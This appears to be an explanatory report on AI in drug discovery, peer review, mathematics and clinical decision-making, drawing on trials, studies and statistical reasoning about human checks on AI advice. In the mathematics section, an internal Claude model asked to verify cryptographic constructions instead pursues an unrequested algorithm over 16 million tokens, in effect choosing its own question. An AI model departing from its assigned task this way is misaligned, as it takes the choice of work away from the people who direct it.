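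So the AI made the choice, but from options that people had narrowed. Insilico's evidence that the program chooses well is also weaker than it might seem. The scientists trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict which targets drug companies would pursue afterwards. This measures how well it predicts the industry's interest, and the industry is often wrong. Ren and colleagues noted that a drug aimed at the wrong target often doesn't fail until phase 2 trials, years later.

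A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. It ran 30 generative models in parallel, according to the law firm Steptoe. The scientists chose the pocket on TNIK that the molecule should fit, specified a chemical bond it had to form there, and asked for a water-repelling part to fill the back of the pocket. Chemists then made some of the proposed compounds and tested them. The early ones bound TNIK strongly but were poor drugs because they dissolved badly, broke down fast in liver preparations, and interfered with enzymes that process other medicines. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming a candidate for further testing.

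Insilico has reasons to describe the division of labour differently to different audiences. In its July 2026 press release, the company emphasises a structure "designed with generative AI". Its two US patents name only human inventors, as required by *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which a US court ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor. Steptoe notes that if a court found that the AI had conceived the molecule, there might be no human inventor to name, and the patent could be invalid. Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, has written that the software produced a varied set of candidates and that choosing among them took "significant human expertise". She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the scientists' 2024 account also shows people making choices at each stage, so the AI supported their decisions, though its advice was unusually influential.

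After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, investigators tested the drug in patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported this phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and possible benefit. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to take one of three doses (18 patients each) or a placebo (17 patients) for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

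The trial mainly tested the drug's safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 70.6 per cent of patients on placebo, 72.2 per cent on the lowest dose and 83.3 per cent in each of the other two dose groups. Xu and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated.

Attention focused on a secondary result, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. This capacity normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the placebo group.

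These intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference between the groups at about 119 ml, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to around 250 ml. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with no benefit. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect.

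Patients who dropped out add to the uncertainty. Buntz (2025) reported in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that 12 of the 18 patients on 60 mg (67 per cent) completed the treatment, compared with 88 per cent of those on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the two approved drugs. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the groups were small, that all the patients lived in China and that 12 weeks is short. Given these limits, the results justify a bigger trial but not prescribing the drug.

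Insilico has begun a phase 3 trial that will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, a professor at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, leads the trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. It expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and perhaps win approval in September 2030, as Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, said that AI speeds up the work before trials, but that development then proceeds at the usual pace.

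People kept the decisions that most directly affect patients. Doctors and company scientists set the doses and designed the trials, each patient chose whether to take part, and regulators will decide whether to approve the drug for sale. Insilico also uses software to forecast the results of its trials, but a forecast does not count as evidence that a drug works.

The wider record gives regulators little reason to be less cautious about AI-originated drugs. According to the analyses that Buntz cites, these drugs have passed phase 2 about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the same as conventional ones. They have done better than conventional drugs in phase 1, but that advantage may not last into later trials (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau gives the example of VRG50635, which Verge Genomics identified with AI as a treatment for ALS, a fatal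 nerve disease, and which did not get beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

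### Reviewing papers and awarding grants

Journals and conferences usually ask other researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. AI's part in this is hard to see because people submit the reviews under their own names.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had substantially written or altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The estimate was based on changes in how often reviewers used certain words. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. The study found no significant rise in AI-modified text in reviews for the *Nature* group of journals. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations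 from start to finish. The two figures don't show a trend, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of reviews. Both also come from AI conferences, whose reviewers are probably quicker than most to use the tools.

A reviewer who submits an AI's verdict without reading the paper has delegated the judgement completely. The editor believes a person made it, but could look for a second opinion if they knew an AI had made it.

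Some funders and publishers have responded with bans. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. Its main concern was confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a chatbot discloses it to a company. Running a model on the NIH's own computers would remove that concern. The publisher Elsevier told reviewers in its 2023 policy not to use generative AI to assess papers because the critical thinking involved was beyond the technology's abilities, an objection that better technology might not remove so easily.

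In July 2025 the NIH also announced that it would not consider proposals substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' own original ideas, and it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. It wanted to keep machine-written applications from overwhelming its human reviewers. A funder that could not keep up might let software do the first sorting, and then no person would read most of the proposals.

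AI can also be used openly in peer review. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave papers an AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review was labelled as such and contained no score or recommendation, so it served as advice, and the people who decided on each paper knew it came from an AI.

### Mathematics, where a machine can check the answer

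Most sciences depend heavily on reviewers because a reader can't easily tell whether a result is right. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, so mathematics is the best place to see whether delegating decisions to AI is still a worry when errors are easy to catch.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method that students learn takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. A related problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Many computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were also hard.

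In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first change removes only about 1 per cent of the steps, and overheads would probably cancel out that saving. The result is important for theoretical reasons, because the hypotheses ruled out any improvement of this kind.

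Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network. That question amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Calculating those entries one at a time is slow, and the fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm starts from a fast method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips operations used only for unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

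An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a certain problem being hard. Claude instead developed an algorithm that made the problem easier, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. It produced 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, with no human input. Nobody had asked for this result, so Claude had in effect chosen which question to work on.

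Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two computer scientists in September and offered them compensation. The scientists simplified and strengthened it, replaced one part of the argument with known results, and added a version that can look up single entries on request. They used it to refute three more conjectures. After they finished writing, another internal model translated the main results into Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

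Lean checks a proof by applying fixed rules that people wrote and can inspect, whereas an AI reviewer gives an opinion. The rules are the same whether the proof comes from Claude or a professor. As with the thermostat, people set the criteria in advance, even if one could say that a machine decided the result was true. Someone must still confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the statement in the paper, though that is far less work than checking the whole proof.

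Easy checking therefore removes most of the worry about error. Claude could have produced a thousand false proofs that night without misleading anyone, as long as people believed only proofs that passed the check.

The worry about purpose remains. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving problems, they argued, is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is understanding. A proof that nobody understands would fully meet the benchmark without achieving that goal.

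Other mathematicians had said something similar that summer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, called for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. Harris (2026), who helped write it, said in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the discipline's primary goal is to expand human understanding. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the Union's committee on publishing, praised AI as an honest "research assistant" but called most of what was going on "a total mess", as quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

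The 3SUM result partly supports both the companies and their critics. People did come to understand the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams called it a great success for their field, because reductions built to show that problems were hard now make many of them faster to solve. But that understanding required work by two specialists after the machine had finished. They also made decisions that no proof checker could make, such as which new hypotheses should replace the two disproved ones. If companies produce proofs faster than specialists can study and understand them, mathematics will accumulate results that nobody has learned from.

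Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding fits this case fairly well. Software can establish that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is worth knowing. A theorem that nobody understands does not harm patients, though, so the medallists' objection is more about the future of mathematics than about safety.

### Why a drug can't be checked like a proof

Lean cannot check whether rentosertib helps people with lung fibrosis. It checks that a theorem follows from axioms mathematicians have agreed on, but biologists have no complete list of rules from which to derive a drug's effects, so they have to give the drug to people and wait for the results.

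Faster computers cannot shorten a year-long trial, and patients differ so much that investigators need hundreds of them to tell a real effect from chance. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and had a candidate molecule about 18 months after it began. If the schedule holds, it will learn in December 2029 whether the AI chose well. By then, some patients will have spent a year taking a drug that may do nothing for them or may injure their livers.

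Biologists can quickly measure how tightly a molecule binds to TNIK, and an AI system can use the result to improve its designs. But binding is only a proxy, as Insilico's chemists found when their first strong binders were unusable as drugs. Lung capacity is a better proxy, but patients mainly want to live longer and breathe more easily. Tests that come closer to measuring what patients care about generally take longer and cost more.

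Faster discovery doesn't relieve this bottleneck and may make it worse. Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a drug candidate, compared with two and a half to four years at conventional companies. By July 2026 it had named 31 candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. As more companies work at this speed, they will have more promising molecules than they can afford to test, and people or AI systems will have to choose among them.

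That choice is easy to delegate because it looks like routine sorting, but it is also where mistakes are hardest to find. A trial will probably expose a useless drug that software wrongly favoured, but a good drug that it wrongly rejected never reaches a trial, so neither the company nor the patients who needed the drug will ever learn that it worked.

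## How do patients fare when AI takes part in medical decisions?

In the largest trials so far, patients did about as well, and in some respects better, when AI took part in decisions about their care. The clearest gains are in breast screening, where radiologists working with AI found more cancers. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have helped clinicians record better diagnoses and treatment plans, but investigators have not detected a difference in how patients recover. These trials do not show whether AI saves lives, because very few patients die during the months or years of follow-up.

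### A radiologist and a risk score

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or one in which AI chose which scans needed a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results.

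In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, according to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan and one read each of the others, with the AI's findings to help them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans had a single reader. The AI only advised radiologists on whether a woman might have cancer, but its score alone determined whether a second radiologist read her scan.

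*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent fewer readings to do with AI. Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them only does harm. The investigators therefore chose as their main outcome interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that come to light before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

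There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they could. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12 per cent reduction. The rate in the trial was 12 per cent lower, but the true effect could be anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

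Screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both. The rise in cancers caught does not necessarily mean patients benefited, because it counts harmless tumours as well as deadly ones. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Without AI, the rest of the extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening, years later or never. Encouragingly, fewer of these interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or at a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48), although the investigators did not test whether chance could explain the differences.

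Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which the trial did not measure. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who runs a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the investigators had tested only one AI system in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. Evidence from elsewhere is reassuring on that point, though weaker in design. A non-randomised study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and clinics recalled slightly fewer women with AI.

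### Advice in a Nairobi clinic

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one, see most of the patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to look for mistakes during a visit. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may then ignore.

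Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025 to 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly given half its clinicians an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The panel found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one avoided for every 14 visits.

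Some of that improvement may reflect longer notes rather than better care, because the doctors judged written records and clinicians with the tool wrote more. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients are also imperfect judges of their care. Those given unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those given only suitable ones.

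Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they described two deaths that they thought good use of it might have prevented. The first patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The software was running silently for comparison and raised several red alerts that nobody could see. The second was an infant with a fever and low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The software recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert, because the display was unreliable in the first weeks.

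*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous trial in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other.

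After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the investigators estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The adjustment reverses the raw comparison because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for instance, accounted for 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the other. But the adjusted result isn't statistically significant either, and is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could miss a smaller benefit that might still be well worth having, such as preventing one failure in five.

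An independent panel of Kenyan family doctors found that clinicians with the tool again recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Their patients did no better, partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever or a cough recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can make little difference. Penda's clinics also already had regular audits and feedback, and the clinicians often ignored good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, the clinicians' usual mistake in these cases must have been following too little of it.

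In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians to respond to alerts and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from more than a third to a fifth. The trial included no such incentives. If the benefit depends on managers pressing clinicians to comply, it is harder to maintain that the AI merely advises.

### When no doctor looks

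*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial that went further than MASAI. It covered 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI method, scans that the software classified as low-risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut the radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

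The AI approach also raised the number of women called back for tests by 14.8 per cent, more than the investigators had set as acceptable. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady. The extra recalls were therefore no more likely to be false alarms than the usual ones, but each false alarm still frightened a healthy woman.

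The investigators applied both methods to every woman's scan, so two radiologists also read the scans that the AI cleared. This protected the women, but it also meant that the trial did not measure what happens to patients when a clinic relies on the software. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, wrote that clinics would need automatic checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before adopting the method, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

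Software has also worked without a specialist in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez reviews, an AI system detected 87.2 per cent of cases, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease. It would be a poor replacement for an eye specialist who misses fewer cases, but the alternative may be no examination at all, as in the district without a radiologist.

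### The doctor, the AI and the two together

The most important comparison for Balestrero's warning is between doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors using AI. If doctors using AI do best, keeping the doctor in charge is good for patients and there is nothing to argue about. If AI alone does best, as in the hypothetical emergency where doctors lost lives by overruling the software, keeping the doctor in charge makes patients worse off.

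Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases and earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the same kind of cases, but with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

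In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The doctors then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
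| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

The percentages in the first two rows are scores on a marking scheme, and those in the last row are the share of correct answers. Chanda and colleagues do not state how often CORA was right on the questions the doctors saw, but their counts imply 644 of 736. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90 per cent in their abstract and 87 per cent in their results, and neither figure differs significantly from the doctors' scores with AI.

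AI helped the doctors in two of these trials, but doctors using AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of them. The pattern is common. Goh and colleagues later ran a trial on managing patients' treatment, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but did not outscore GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' review of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed either alone less often than expected.

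Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors had asked the model poor questions, stuck to their own early guesses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they tested none of these explanations. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has better evidence for the last one. His team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that an AI model beat 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave its advice too little weight, which he calls automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises his talk, adds that the AI helped most when its prediction was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain.

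Everett and colleagues got better results by carefully designing how doctors consulted the AI. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, while others wrote down their own answers before seeing it. The two groups had similar overall scores, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, even though they had less time to form an independent view.

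The AI's view was not always independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that a clinician's diagnosis can reappear in the model's answer as though the model had reached it alone. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for an independent second opinion will be more confident than she should be.

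These trials do not show that AI is already the better doctor, because a written case contains facts that somebody has already gathered and sorted, and gathering them is much of a doctor's work. AI looks less impressive when it has to gather the facts itself. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares consultations by video link. Primary care doctors scored 84 per cent on their lists of possible diagnoses, and an AI system scored 73 per cent. On treatment plans, the doctors scored 90 per cent and the AI 82 per cent. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in taking a thorough medical history. Each group had 30 consultations, so the differences in the diagnosis and treatment scores could be partly due to chance.

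Another system, Google's AMIE, interviewed 100 real patients by text before their appointments, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). The patients then saw a clinician as usual, so the study provides little evidence of what would have happened without a clinician.

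Goh, Everett and the Kenyan investigators all used versions of GPT-4, though, which newer models have long since surpassed. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Better models should raise the scores of doctors who use AI, but they will also raise the score of AI working alone, and the next example shows why doctors may find it harder to add anything.

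### What a doctor's check is worth

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 5 per cent of cases, and a doctor checks all of its advice. She catches a third of the AI's errors, but she also replaces 2 per cent of its correct advice with wrong advice.

Out of 3,000 patients, the AI is wrong about 150. The doctor catches 50 of these errors and misses 100. The AI is right about the other 2,850 patients, but she overrules it for 57 of them. That leaves 157 patients with a wrong decision, or 5.2 per cent, compared with 150 if she had accepted all of the AI's advice without checking it. Her review makes the results slightly worse, even though she catches a third of the AI's errors and rarely rejects correct advice.

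In general, if *e* is the share of cases in which the AI errs, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor catches and *o* the share of correct advice that she overrules, then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The doctor's check lowers the error rate only if *c* divided by *o* is greater than (1 − *e*) divided by *e*, where *c* is the share of wrong advice she rejects, *o* is the share of correct advice she rejects, and *e* is the AI's error rate. If the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases, she must be more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. The doctor in this example is about 17 times as likely, so her check raises the error rate. She would break even if she caught 38 per cent of the errors instead of 33, or overruled 1.75 per cent of the correct advice instead of 2.

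If an AI errs in only 1 per cent of cases, a doctor who reviews its advice improves the results only by being more than 99 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. With so few errors to catch, almost any habit of second-guessing does more harm than good. A doctor whose skill hasn't changed can therefore start to make results worse as the software improves.

The rates in this example are invented, but the counts that Chanda and colleagues published allow the same calculation. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those, about a third, but they reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, or 10 per cent. To match CORA's accuracy, they would have needed to be seven times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, and they were about three times as likely. In most of the 67, the doctor had started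 with a wrong answer and kept it.

Some errors are more serious than others, and a simple count doesn't reflect this. If the 50 errors our doctor catches are missed tumours and the 57 she introduces are unnecessary recalls, her check is plainly worth having, even though it increases the total. A hospital deciding whether to keep its human check should therefore ask which errors doctors catch as well as how many.

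Doctors could also review only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Say the software marks 300 of the 3,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 90 of its 150 errors. If the doctor reviews only those cases, and corrects and introduces errors at the same rates as before, she catches 30 errors and adds about 4. That leaves 124 errors, fewer than the AI makes alone and far fewer than when the doctor checks every case. Uncertain cases are probably hard for doctors too, so she might catch fewer. Rajpurkar proposes a similar arrangement, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. But in this example the AI decides alone for 2,700 patients, so the arrangement that causes the fewest errors is also the one that Balestrero's warning most clearly covers.

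### Signing off

The doctor in the example misses two thirds of the AI's errors. Experiments in which doctors receive deliberately wrong advice suggest that this is not too pessimistic. The most striking estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, whose work Sánchez describes. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

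The experiment shows that faulty software can mislead radiologists and that experience protects them only partly. It can't show how often this happens at work, because the software was wrong more often than any clinic would accept and no patient's health depended on the readings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a far smaller figure for a real system, from a randomised crossover trial. The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist did harm by adopting its error in only 12 readings.

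Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to remove the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, investigators randomly gave 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI either a language model's ordinary suggestions or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The doctors who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The course may still have helped somewhat, since the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

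Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. Jabbour and colleagues randomly showed clinicians biased AI recommendations, some with a picture of what had influenced the software. The bias made their diagnoses less accurate, and *AI Consilium* reports that the pictures did not fix this. In the dermatology study, doctors' responses to CORA's mistakes depended on how they judged its citations. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the citations didn't support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the citations did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large.

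AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, they typically found 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. They evidently took the absence of a mark as a sign that the scan was clear.

A doctor who signs off in such conditions still passes the test that separates advice from delegation, because nothing happens until she acts. But her signature can be necessary without affecting the result. A more demanding test is whether she would reject the AI's advice when it is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, which affected no real patients, the inexperienced radiologists mostly repeated the AI's errors.

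The Nairobi clinicians pass this test because they rejected or watered down most of the red alerts they saw. But the panel thought most of those decisions were wrong. The same decisions that show clinicians are still using their own judgement can therefore also show that patients are missing out on better advice. *Antiqua et nova* requires that treatment decisions stay with people, and these clinicians met that requirement whether they were right or wrong.

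Whether a doctor accepts good advice and rejects bad advice depends largely on how easily she can check it. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but to check a language model's diagnosis, she may have to work through the whole case, so the AI saves her no work. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. It fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. Being misled by bad advice may not be specific to AI, however. In a related experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

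Doctors see an AI program's alerts one patient at a time, so they have no way to detect some of its failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms.

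Obermeyer and colleagues found a subtler fault in software that selected patients for extra care. The software used each patient's past treatment costs as a measure of illness. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated the Black patients as healthier. The researchers estimated that measuring illness directly would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor could have reviewed and approved each selection carefully without noticing the mistake, because it came from the designers' choice of what the software should predict.

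### After the AI is switched off

A doctor can catch an AI's errors only if she could have reached the right answer without it, and she may lose that ability if she stops practising it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with this help and 40.4 per cent without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

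Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had got used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients.

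Nobody assigned the doctors at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be the cause, including the season, the types of patients and the workload. Once a centre has AI, staff may also use it more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change the mix of patients who get the ordinary procedure. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers recorded. Three months of data from one country also cannot show whether the effect lasts.

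Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors might have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they might have recognised them as well as ever but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's help. Lost skill would call for retraining, whereas a careless habit might disappear after a week without the AI. Researchers could tell which had happened by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing all of them without it at intervals during the year and again after a break.

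The fall in detection without AI also has to be weighed against the gain with it. If detection rises by 14 points when doctors use AI, as in Repici's trial, and falls by 6 when they then work without it, a hospital that used AI in more than about 30 per cent of colonoscopies would still find adenomas in more patients than before it adopted AI. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the gain was only about 9 points, which would raise the threshold to about 40 per cent. These estimates combine results from different hospitals and are only a rough guide. They do suggest that deskilling puts patients most at risk when their doctor trained or worked with AI and now has to work without it, because the system has failed or the doctor's new hospital can't afford one.

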